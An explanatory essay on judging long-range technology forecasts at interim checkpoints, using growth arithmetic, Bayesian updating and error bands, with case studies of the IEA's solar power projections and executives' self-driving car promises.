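# Judging a long-range technology forecast part-way: how to tell whether a trend is on track for a later window

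## What an early check on a long-range forecast can show

People who study forecasting usually call a forecast long-range if it looks ten or more years ahead, though most of the same difficulties arise at five. Governments, companies and scientists make such forecasts about population, energy, war and, very often, new technology to decide what to build and prepare for. A typical technology forecast names a change and a period, such as AI systems taking over most of the work in some branch of research between 2028 and 2033.

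Anyone who has to act on that claim in 2026 or 2027 must do so before knowing whether it will come true. The evidence available by then, such as test scores, prices, sales and user surveys, may or may not move with the outcome. An early check is an attempt to work out how much weight to give that evidence.

### Windows, checkpoints and indicators

The *window* is the period in which a forecaster predicts the event will happen, here 2028 to 2033. A *checkpoint* is a date before or during the window when someone compares the evidence with the forecast. The evidence comes from *indicators*, measured quantities that bear on a claim nobody can yet check directly.

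Medical researchers have long run clinical trials that measure biomarkers in place of long-term survival. *YC Bench* (2026), a test of how well forecasters can pick the best start-ups from each group that the investor Y Combinator funds, cites such trials. A start-up's fate takes seven to ten years to become clear, so the test instead uses a score available before the companies present themselves to investors.

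An indicator is of little use until someone specifies how it converts into the outcome. Technology companies that run online experiments distinguish between the indicator and the conversion. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines a proxy metric as a single short-run measure that may be informative about the long run, and a surrogate index as a prediction of the long-run result from such measures. The simplest index multiplies the short-run effect by a conversion factor. A company can estimate that factor from old experiments whose later results it knows, but there are no completed AI transformations from which to estimate one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and revised by human researchers, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

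Adding more indicators does not solve this problem. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compares two models that predict whether a technical capability will advance in a given year. One used only four measures of how the frontier had moved in the past, and the other added twenty measures of the products on the market. The extra measures made the predictions less accurate in most of the 19 test years, from 2005 to 2023. When the larger model gave a high probability of an advance, advances happened less often than it predicted.

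A forecast's *resolution criteria* are the written rule and the data source that decide whether it came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, compares forecasts that are easy to check with ones that are not. Forecasters in 1980 expected world population to rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and anyone can look up whether it did. Forecasters in 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" at some date between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only from age 15.

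Forecasts about AI are very sensitive to wording. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues summarise, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires firms to deploy the machines, but 69 years is a large gap for that difference to explain. A check in 2027 would be nearly useless unless it specified which of the two forecasts it was testing.

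*Trend extrapolation* means forecasting by assuming the past growth rate will continue unchanged. Muehlhauser suggests it as one possible baseline, because without a baseline a good forecaster looks the same as one who picked easy questions. If extrapolating the trend gives a date of 2033 or earlier for an event, its arrival by then will show that the trend held but will reveal little about the forecaster's insight.

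### Level, growth and acceleration

When people call a technology "on course", they conflate three claims: that some quantity will reach a stated level by a stated date, that it will keep growing at its present rate, and that its growth will speed up.

A logarithmic scale makes the differences visible. On such a scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage draws a straight line, and the steepness of the line is its growth rate. The *doubling time*, how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate, expresses the same thing in years. If it goes from $y_1$ to $y_2$ over $t$ years, then

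$$\text{doubling time} = t \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(y_2/y_1)}.$$

A rise from 5 to 20 in three years is two doublings, which gives a doubling time of a year and a half.

*Acceleration* is a rise in the growth rate, measured on a stated scale and against a stated earlier period. The scale matters because a series that doubles every year, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, bends upwards on an ordinary chart even though its growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic chart the same series is a straight line, which would bend upwards only if growth accelerated, for example if the doubling time fell from twelve months to eight.

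One of the three claims can easily be true while another is false. A quantity that stands at 16% of its target in 2026 and has been doubling every year could slow to one doubling every 2.6 years and still reach the target by 2033, so the level claim would hold even though growth had slowed by more than half. A quantity at 0.1% of its target could cut its doubling time from two years to one and still be at only 13% seven years later. Three more years of steady yearly doubling would support a forecast that the trend will continue and count against a forecast that it will speed up, even though both forecasters could cite the same rising chart.

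### Why early readings mislead

A quantity that starts at 1% of its final level and doubles every year needs about 6.6 doublings to reach that level, which takes under seven years. It stays below 10% for the first three years.

Suppose a sceptic has only the readings from the start to year 3 and draws the best-fitting straight line through them. The line rises by 2.3 percentage points a year and is within 0.9 points of all four readings. If extended, it reaches 100% after about 43 years.

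| Year | Doubling every year | Straight line fitted to years 0–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 16% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 11.8% |
| 6 | 64% | 14.1% |
| 7 | 100% (reached during the year) | 16.4% |

Perfect measurements could distinguish a doubling trend from a straight line by year 3, because only the doubling trend keeps a constant ratio between readings. But measurement errors are proportionally largest when values are small. An error of one percentage point is half of a 2% reading but only about a thirtieth of a 32% reading. Waiting two more years therefore settles the question, even though a better analysis of the first three years may not.

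A quantity is *on track* at a checkpoint if its value matches what the forecast implied for that date, within the forecast's stated error. These implied values can look far too low. A forecast that a quantity will double every year and reach 100% in 2033 implies 1.6% in 2027 and 12.5% in 2030. A critic who expected equal progress each year would wrongly fail the forecast at both dates. But a forecaster could excuse almost any low value by predicting faster growth later, so the growth rate has to be stated beforehand.

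How much error to allow is a question with a partly mathematical answer. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a fixed average amount plus an unpredictable shock. Forecasts then go wrong for two reasons. The shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has only estimated the average movement from a limited history, so that a small mistake in the slope grows with every year of extrapolation. If the shocks are independent, with standard deviation $K$, and the forecaster has $m$ past yearly changes to learn from, the variance of the error $\tau$ years ahead is

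$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

With five years of history and shocks of about 20% a year, the typical error is a factor of about 1.25 in either direction one year ahead and about 2.3 seven years ahead. An acceptable miss at a 2027 checkpoint is therefore much smaller than an acceptable miss in 2033, and a forecaster who claims the same narrow band for both has not accounted for uncertainty in the slope.

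### How far an observation should move a belief

Suppose someone gives the claim about 2028 to 2033 a 20% chance. A year later an indicator crosses some threshold, and the crossing was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That factor of three is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the observation under one claim divided by its probability under the rival claim. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form in odds:

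$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The observation more than doubles the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

If both sides expected the observation equally, the ratio is one and the 20% stays at 20%. Much of what people offer as confirmation is of this kind. When optimists and sceptics alike expect next year's AI models to score higher on coding tests, higher scores are no evidence for either view. Disappointing numbers can also fail to favour either side. Believers in a "productivity J-curve" expect measured productivity to sag while firms reorganise around a new technology, so weak early figures fit their view and the sceptics' about equally well.

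If the checkpoint passes without a crossing, that is also evidence about the claim. Suppose the crossing had a 60% chance of happening by then if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, which gives the ratio of three. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, and an initial 20% probability that the claim is true falls to 11%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a similar case, from a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together people worried about AI catastrophe and sceptics. It reports that the worried group would become less worried if years of progress passed without a certain set of dangerous capabilities appearing.

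A high likelihood ratio is not enough to make an indicator worth watching, however. Replace the 60% and 20% with 3% and 1%. The ratio is still three, but the crossing will almost certainly not happen, and when it does not, the 20% slips to 19.7%. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use a measure that takes account of this, the value of information. It starts from entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which measures uncertainty in bits and is largest when a claim stands at 50%. If the observation has probability $q$, and the belief $p$ would move to $p_1$ with it and $p_0$ without it, the value is the expected drop in uncertainty:

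$$H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0).$$

The likely crossing is worth 0.084 bits and the unlikely one 0.003, a thirtyfold difference between two indicators with the same likelihood ratio.

Good early checks are hard to find. Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where users bet on real events, and had language models propose a nearer-term question for each, due to resolve within a 30-day window. They scored each proposal by how far the market price of the main question moved around the time the nearer one resolved. Leading models of early 2026 only narrowly beat a baseline of random timing. The narrow margin may partly reflect the market rather than the models, since traders who see an answer coming adjust their bets before it arrives. For the same reason, forecasters learn little on the day from a milestone that everyone saw coming. In *Conditional Trees*,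 McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to human experts, asking them to build branching networks of questions about the risks from AI.

The weak point of this method is that the probabilities, including the factor of three, are people's judgements, and after the fact people tend to judge in their own favour. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, want rival camps to write down their probabilities before the data arrive. In their example, sceptics of long-range forecasting give a particular result in a future study a 10% chance, and the opposing camp gives it 50%. If the result appears, an onlooker who began undecided between the camps should become 83% confident in the opposing camp. If it does not, the onlooker's confidence in that camp should fall only to 36%, because the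 camp thought failure as likely as success.

The strength of evidence from several indicators can be multiplied together only if the indicators are independent given the claim. Two test scores that rise because of the same new model are closer to one observation than to two. Checking repeatedly until a result crosses a threshold creates a related problem, which statisticians have developed sequential testing methods to handle.

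### Late or wrong

A forecast can miss because the change is late, or because the forecast was wrong and the change was never going to reach the predicted level. Preparations remain useful if the change is late, but may not if it stops at a fifth of the expected level.

Early on, a trend that is only slower than forecast can look like one that will level off. In the earlier example, a quantity starts at 1% and should double every year, reaching 8% by year 3. A year 3 reading between 5% and 6% could fit either kind of trend. A series that doubles every fifteen months would be at 5.3%, and would reach 100% a little over eight years from the start. A series that nearly doubles each year at first but levels off at 20% would be slightly higher, at 5.9%. By year 6, the slow series would be at 28% and the capped one at 15%, with its growth clearly slowing. After a shortfall, the growth rate since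 the last checkpoint is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

Forecasters can keep saying indefinitely that a predicted event is only running late, and some do. This explanation is worth considering when it comes with a new growth rate, a new date and a new checkpoint value, which for the slow series would be 16% at year 5. If the predicted date moves back by a year every year, the event is not getting any closer. The original forecast must still be judged by its resolution criteria: if it placed an event between 2028 and 2033 and the event happens in 2034, the forecast was false, however reasonable it was.

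Forecasts of a single event, with no rising quantity to track, need different arithmetic. Tetlock and colleagues give the usual formula: if the yearly chance is $f$ and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in $T$ years is $1-(1-f)^T$. A 60% chance over the six years from 2028 to 2033 corresponds to about 14% a year. If 2028 passes without the event and the yearly chance stays the same, the probability for the rest of the window is still 53%. A sceptic who concludes at the end of 2028 that the forecast was wrong is therefore far too early, at least if the forecaster spread the risk evenly.

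### Why the historical record is thin

Muehlhauser examined how forecasts over ten years or more had turned out and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from their track record. The wording was vague, data were missing, and the forecasters had rarely attached probabilities. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether being right half the time is a poor result, as it would be for someone who claimed 90% confidence, or a good one, as it would be for someone who claimed 50%. Most exercises also offered no baseline for comparison. Incentives were weak, and it seems that nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever went back to check the forecasts. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts to avoid some of these problems, but its results were also hard to learn from.

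In the LessWrong forum discussion *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a commenter objected that the question is too general because some long-range forecasts are trivially easy and others are hopeless. That seems right, and the best available data support it.

Those data come from Tetlock and colleagues, who in 2022 scored predictions that specialists and educated non-specialists had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The participants estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092,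 a difference well within chance), and error grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons. The nuclear specialists' error rose from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at twenty-five, but at the longer ranges they still did better than two simple rules, predicting no change and repeating the historical frequency.

The evidence is limited. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with no step between zero and 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm. Over 25 years, only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. AI between 2028 and 2033 is a faster-moving subject, so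 neither error rate applies to it, and the size of an acceptable miss has to be based on how the particular indicator has behaved in the past.

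## Solar power: expert forecasts that stayed low while the trend held

Solar power is a good case for working out how large a miss is acceptable, because analysts have recorded its costs and yearly sales for decades and forecast both many times. The most influential forecasts of its growth were far too low for about twenty years. Simply extending the past cost trend did much better.

### Two decades of flat lines

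The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year with several scenarios for the world's energy supply. For much of this period, the central scenario was the New Policies Scenario, in which governments carry out the policies they have announced and add no others.

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted this scenario's projections from successive editions against the solar capacity actually added worldwide each year. The line for actual additions gets steeper over time, while each projection is nearly flat and starts higher than the one before. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes Hoekstra as saying that every edition since 2002 had assumed the industry "would hardly grow or even contract".

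In the 2011 edition, the agency projected that solar electricity would grow by 15% a year, from 20 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2009 to 740 TWh in 2035, according to pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011). Solar panels generated about 2,800 TWh in 2025, according to agency figures cited in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That is nearly four times the projection for 2035, with ten years to go. Growth since 2009 averaged 36% a year.

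The flat forecasts are easiest to see in yearly additions of new capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW). In early 2016, ScienceAlert reports, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected additions of about 50 GW a year, levelling out and starting to decline from 2017. Its 2018 outlook had additions shrinking to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). But the world added 150 GW in 2021, pv magazine (2022) reported. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 452 GW of additions in 2023, 595 GW in 2024 and 664 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Even the IEA's net-zero scenario, in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, was cautious. In its 2022 version, additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, as Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University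 point out in pv magazine.

Whether the world has already passed that peak depends on which count is used. The IEA's own figure for 2025 is 605 GW, while pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026) gives the International Renewable Energy Agency's as 511 GW. De l'Epine (2026) notes one source of confusion in slides for an IEA research programme, which is that some countries report the direct-current rating of the panels and others the smaller alternating-current capacity that reaches the grid. The highest count is 30% above the lowest, a wider gap than the market's growth that year. A projection of 50 GW clearly failed, even without resolution criteria, but a forecast of 600 GW for 2025 would need them because it would be true or false depending on the source.

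The IEA's latest long-range outlook again shows roughly flat annual additions. Its 2025 edition has them averaging 540 GW a year to 2035 in one main scenario and 650 GW in the other, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This time the forecast may be right. By SolarPower Europe's count, growth in annual installations slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% and then 12% in the next two years. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW in 2025* reports that the association expects installations to fall 8% in 2026, mainly because of China, and to grow again in 2027. The IEA's newest medium-term forecast, reported by Touriño Jacobo (2026) in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, averages about 600 GW a year. If additions do stay near that level, the IEA will deserve credit for the number but less for its method, because a forecaster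 who predicts a plateau every year will be right whenever one occurs.

### Why the misses did not count against the method

Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency started each year's projection from the latest actual figure but kept the slope roughly level. Each new chart therefore matched the data up to the present and didn't show the previous year's error.

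The IEA tells its critics that its scenarios are not forecasts. It wrote in its 2024 outlook that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast" (quoted in Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*) and that it aims to inform decision-makers, not to predict what they will do. It gave a similar warning about its Current Policies Scenario in 2025. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050* notes that the agency also said this scenario should not be read as "business as usual".

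This argument has some merit. The claim "If governments do only what they have announced, additions will stay near 50 GW" is conditional, and governments did more than they had announced. The miss therefore shows that the condition failed, but it may show nothing about the model.

But a conditional claim can still be checked by putting the policies that governments did adopt into the model and seeing whether its projections are then accurate. In a 2020 opinion piece for pv magazine USA, *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth*, Hoekstra says that many people had tried to allow for new policies, that the projections were still very wrong, and that the agency had not responded, as far as Hoekstra could tell. To explain the whole gap, governments would have had to add large unplanned subsidies every year.

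Koomey also finds a contradiction within the scenarios. Each doubling of cumulative panel production has historically cut the unit cost by 20% to 25%. If the world starts from 500 GW, roughly its total in 2018, and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, the total doubles 2.3 times. That would cut costs by 40% to 49%, yet annual purchases in the scenario don't rise. It is also unclear why, if policy alone had produced the past growth, that growth should stop at once while the policies remain in place. Koomey suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on solar's share of the grid.

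An institution can reasonably treat each low projection as weak evidence of bias and still be wrong to dismiss a long run of them. Suppose that a sound method would come in too low in 70% of editions, because governments add solar policies more often than they withdraw them, and that a biased method would do so in 95%. One low projection then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.36 in favour of bias, but ten in a row have a ratio of about 21 if they are independent. Long-range misses are not independent, since one boom in 2023 makes a dozen earlier editions wrong at once. First-year misses are closer to independent because each concerns a different year's additions, and according to the same opinion piece, the projections missed in the first year in almost every edition. The percentages here are invented, but the agency and its critics could have written down similar ones in 2005.

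Two other facts weaken the "not a forecast" defence. In *Committed to a secure and sustainable energy future for all*, a 2019 letter to critics, Birol, the agency's director, described its work as analysis of "where the global energy system and emissions are headed", and most readers took it that way. The agency also publishes a medium-term report that it does call a forecast, and it had to raise that one too. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, found that the report's expected growth in all renewables rose by 76% between the 2020 and 2022 editions. The agency attributed the last revision partly to a wave of new policies.

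The agency was not the only forecaster to underestimate solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, a level the industry passed within about two years. The agency's outlooks were also good on much of what they covered. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer reviewed the editions from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. A reader who judged the agency on its overall record had good reason to trust it, but would have been misled about solar, the one part of the energy system that was growing exponentially.

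### What energy models expected of costs

The policy defence is harder to apply to costs. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

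A system that cost 100 in 2010 would have cost 77 in 2020 if costs had fallen by 2.6% a year, and 54 if they had fallen by 6% a year. The actual cost in 2020 was about 20.

Way and colleagues made a second comparison using only the IEA and academic scenarios with the strictest climate policies and the fastest innovation. Their projections of the cost of solar electricity were still consistently too high. If missing policies had been the main problem, these projections should have been close to the actual costs.

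The forecasts stayed low partly because modellers imposed limits by hand. Many models contain a floor cost, below which a technology's cost can never fall, and a cap on how fast anyone can build it. Modellers add these limits because cheaper panels lead to more construction, which makes panels cheaper still, and an unconstrained model would build solar farms implausibly fast. Actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and they observe that the limits always make renewables more expensive and scarcer in the results.

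Their alternative is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. A simple version published in 2010 predicted 2020 solar costs far more accurately than any projection from the agency or the models at the time. Their own tests on past solar data also look good, but these take the later growth of production as given, so they test whether costs follow production and not whether anyone could have foreseen that growth.

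### An error band around a trend

Being closer than the energy models is a low bar. To judge a trend part-way, one needs to know how far from it a healthy technology normally strays, and *How predictable is technological progress?* supplies an estimate from dozens of technologies. Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift, written out for the logarithm $y_t$ of a technology's cost in year $t$, is

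$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$ (textbooks often write $\sigma$). The usual practice is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat a bad year as a temporary wobble around it. Here a bad year shifts every later value, because next year's cost starts from this year's.

A forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, so the estimate has variance $K^2/m$. Projecting it forward $\tau$ years multiplies the drift estimate's error by $\tau$, which contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$ to the variance of the forecast error. Future shocks add $K^2\tau$, and the sum is the earlier error formula, $K^2(\tau + \tau^2/m)$.

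Farmer and Lafond began with 66 cost histories, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant decline. These range from transistors, whose cost fell about 50% a year on a logarithmic scale, to American milk, at 2%. For each technology, they chose a past year, estimated the drift from the five most recent changes up to then, forecast costs for each later year up to twenty years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated $K$ so that they could pool the errors across technologies.

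The forecast errors grew with the horizon, as the formula implies. They shrank when the forecasts used longer histories, which would not happen if old data were misleading about the present trend. At horizons beyond eleven years, there was some sign that progress was slower than predicted.

The example technology has a cost index of 100, a drift of −0.10 a year, $K = 0.1$ and ten years of history. These values are typical, since a technology improving at that rate in Farmer and Lafond's data has a $K$ of about 0.1. At two years the variance is $0.01 \times (2 + 0.4) = 0.024$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.155. At five years the variance is $0.01 \times (5 + 2.5) = 0.075$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.274. The table shows the resulting bands, converted back from logarithms. Its last column allows for correlated shocks, which are discussed below.

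| | Forecast cost | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations | Two, with correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 82 | 70 to 96 | 60 to 112 | 56 to 119 |
| After 5 years | 61 | 46 to 80 | 35 to 105 | 30 to 124 |

A cost of 95 after two years is within one standard deviation of the expected cost, so a miss of this size is common, even though the technology has made barely a quarter of the expected progress. A cost of 115 would be outside the two-deviation band and would suggest a trend break, a change of slope larger than the usual noise explains. Because $K$ is estimated from only ten changes, 95% coverage strictly requires a slightly wider band of 2.26 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 if $K$ were known perfectly.

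The band is too wide to detect a stall quickly. If progress stopped and the cost stayed at 100, it would still be within two standard deviations after five years and would leave the band only in the seventh. Detecting a stall sooner requires accepting more false alarms or finding an indicator with less noise relative to its drift.

### When good years follow good years

All of this assumes that one year's shock is unrelated to the next. In Farmer and Lafond's data the squared misses were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Positive autocorrelation would explain that: an unusually good year tends to precede another good one, and a bad year another bad one, so that shocks pile up where they would otherwise partly cancel. They modelled it by letting each year's change carry over a fraction $\theta$ of the previous year's shock,

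$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1},$$

where the $v_t$ are independent. A value of $\theta = 0.63$ reproduced the misses at nearly all horizons. This is partly circular, since they chose the value to match the misses, and a direct estimate from the individual histories gave only about 0.25. But the direct estimate produced bands that were too narrow.

In the example, a $\theta$ of 0.63 raises the standard deviation by 20% at two years and 30% at five. It delays the detection of a stall much more. The flat cost that left the band in year seven would now stay inside it for about 26 years, because ten years of history may consist of one lucky run and so be weak evidence of the underlying drift. With thirty years of history, the flat cost would leave the band in the tenth year. When the record is short and the noise is streaky, a trend will rarely fail this test, so passing it is weak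 evidence that the trend is on track.

Farmer and Lafond used data from 1980 to 2013 to estimate a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15 for solar modules. With those values and thirty years of history, a rough calculation for 2010 to 2020 gives a 70% to 76% chance that costs would fall faster than in any of the 2,905 projections that Way and colleagues collected. The exact figure depends on whether shocks are correlated. The actual fall was about one standard deviation larger than the trend implied, which is an ordinary forecast error. The calculation uses a little hindsight, since the data run past 2010, and it applies the behaviour of modules to whole systems, whose other parts have become cheaper more slowly. Even so, every projection had costs falling more slowly than the record suggested.

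Module prices have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, according to IEA PVPS (2026), the agency's research programme on solar power. Even allowing for correlated shocks, that is roughly 2.7 standard deviations below the old trend if the fall took two years, or 1.8 if it took three. The band can show such a departure from the trend, but not its cause. The fall could mean that progress has accelerated, but IEA PVPS attributes it to persistent overcapacity in China's factories. Manufacturers with too much stock can sell modules cheaply for a while without having learned to make them more cheaply.

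### Where the method stops

Solar's cost trend held, but its growth trend held much less well. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the 42.5% yearly growth of 1983 to 2013 and calculated that at this rate solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this as perspective, without error bars, and warned that production departs from an exponential trend more systematically than cost does. Their figures imply about 10% in 2025. Solar actually supplied a little over 8% of electricity that year, or roughly 3% of primary energy, since electricity accounts for about 40% of it. The IEA's flat forecasts were much too low, and this exponential was too high by a factor of three. Successful technologies usually follow an S-curve, in which growth eventually tapers off, but it is hard to predict when growth will slow. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies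 biases in the standard ways of estimating such curves.

The good results on costs also may not hold for every technology. Farmer and Lafond chose their 66 histories mainly because the data existed, and 39 of the 53 they kept are chemicals or metals. The 13 they dropped for lack of clear improvement include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged improvement over each complete history, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. A technology that improved for eight years and then stalled could therefore be dropped, along with its failed forecasts. They found that a random half of the 53 gave similar results, but this doesn't rule out selection bias because all 53 had passed the same filter.

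Way and colleagues say that most technologies do not improve steadily like this. For the vast majority, inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant, as they have for carbon capture over fifty years of commercial use. Someone who picks an indicator in 2026 because its chart already rises smoothly is selecting from the few steady improvers in much the same way, and the error formula does not account for that selection.

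## Self-driving cars: promises for 2020 and a yearly scorecard

Indicators for self-driving cars also improved year after year, but the forecasts were far too optimistic. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would put a car with no steering wheel or pedals into commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. General Motors (GM) said in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

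Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, keeps a list of twenty such promises that executives had made by 2017. One was Jaguar Land Rover's promise of fully autonomous cars by 2024, according to Brooks (2025). Eighteen of the twenty had fallen due by the end of 2025. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none of those eighteen came true on time or has come true since.

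### Why the indicators improved anyway

The companies usually cited the distance their cars had driven as evidence. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, announced in October 2018 that its cars had driven ten million miles on public roads. California also required companies to report how often a human safety driver had to take over from a test car. In the reports from Google and then Waymo, the average distance between takeovers rose from about 1,200 miles in 2015 to about 13,000 in 2019, doubling about every fourteen months.

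These reports did not include the distance between takeovers at which a company could safely remove the safety driver. One strict threshold would be half a million miles, which is about how far American drivers travel between crashes that police record. Most takeovers don't prevent anything that serious, so a car could be safe enough well before it reached that distance. But on the 2015 to 2019 trend, Waymo would not have reached it until around 2025, so even someone who trusted the trend had little reason to expect driverless cars by 2020.

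Both optimists and sceptics expected the improvement, so it did little to show which group was right. In 2018 Brooks described thirty years of slow progress in the driving itself and assumed that it would continue. The series then stopped tracking the product altogether. A commenter in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a forum thread that calvinfo posted, puts Waymo's 2024 figure at about 10,000 miles per takeover, below its 2019 level. Yet by 2024 the company was carrying paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The figure probably fell because safety drivers were by then mostly in cars testing new areas and new software.

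Companies also chose where and when to drive, so a low takeover rate in easy conditions is weak evidence of how the cars would do in harder ones. Brooks recalls that Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, at first stopped its San Francisco service whenever there was a hint of fog. None of the ten cities that Waymo served or had planned for 2026 regularly gets much snow.

Serious crashes are too rare for test driving to measure. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles of driving in the United States. If a fleet's true rate is $r$ deaths per mile, its chance of covering $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/r$. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. As late as January 2025, Brooks quoted a total of 70 million miles for all companies,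 less than 1% of what Americans drive in a day.

Even a low failure rate produces many failures once a service grows. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At one takeover per 13,000 miles, they would have needed about 28 takeovers a day, with no safety driver in the car to take over.

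Many cars can also fail at once, a weakness that an average per mile cannot reveal, however good it is. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some first asked a remote worker to confirm what to do. Brooks recounts that the requests came in faster than staff could handle them, and stopped cars blocked junctions.

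All of these problems arise in turning a demonstration into a service. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. In 2012 Brooks rode in a Waymo predecessor on a Californian highway. For most of those years, researchers worked on the driving and paid little attention to picking people up, dropping them off or dealing with police and tow trucks. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse the pace of research, where a gold rush can bring a major new variation every six months, with that of deployment, which usually takes decades for hardware.

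### The form of Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. The predictions take three forms. "NET 2028" (no earlier than) means the event will not happen before 2028. "BY 2031" means it will happen by 2031, and a NET and a BY together make a window. "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050, which begins days after Brooks's 95th birthday.

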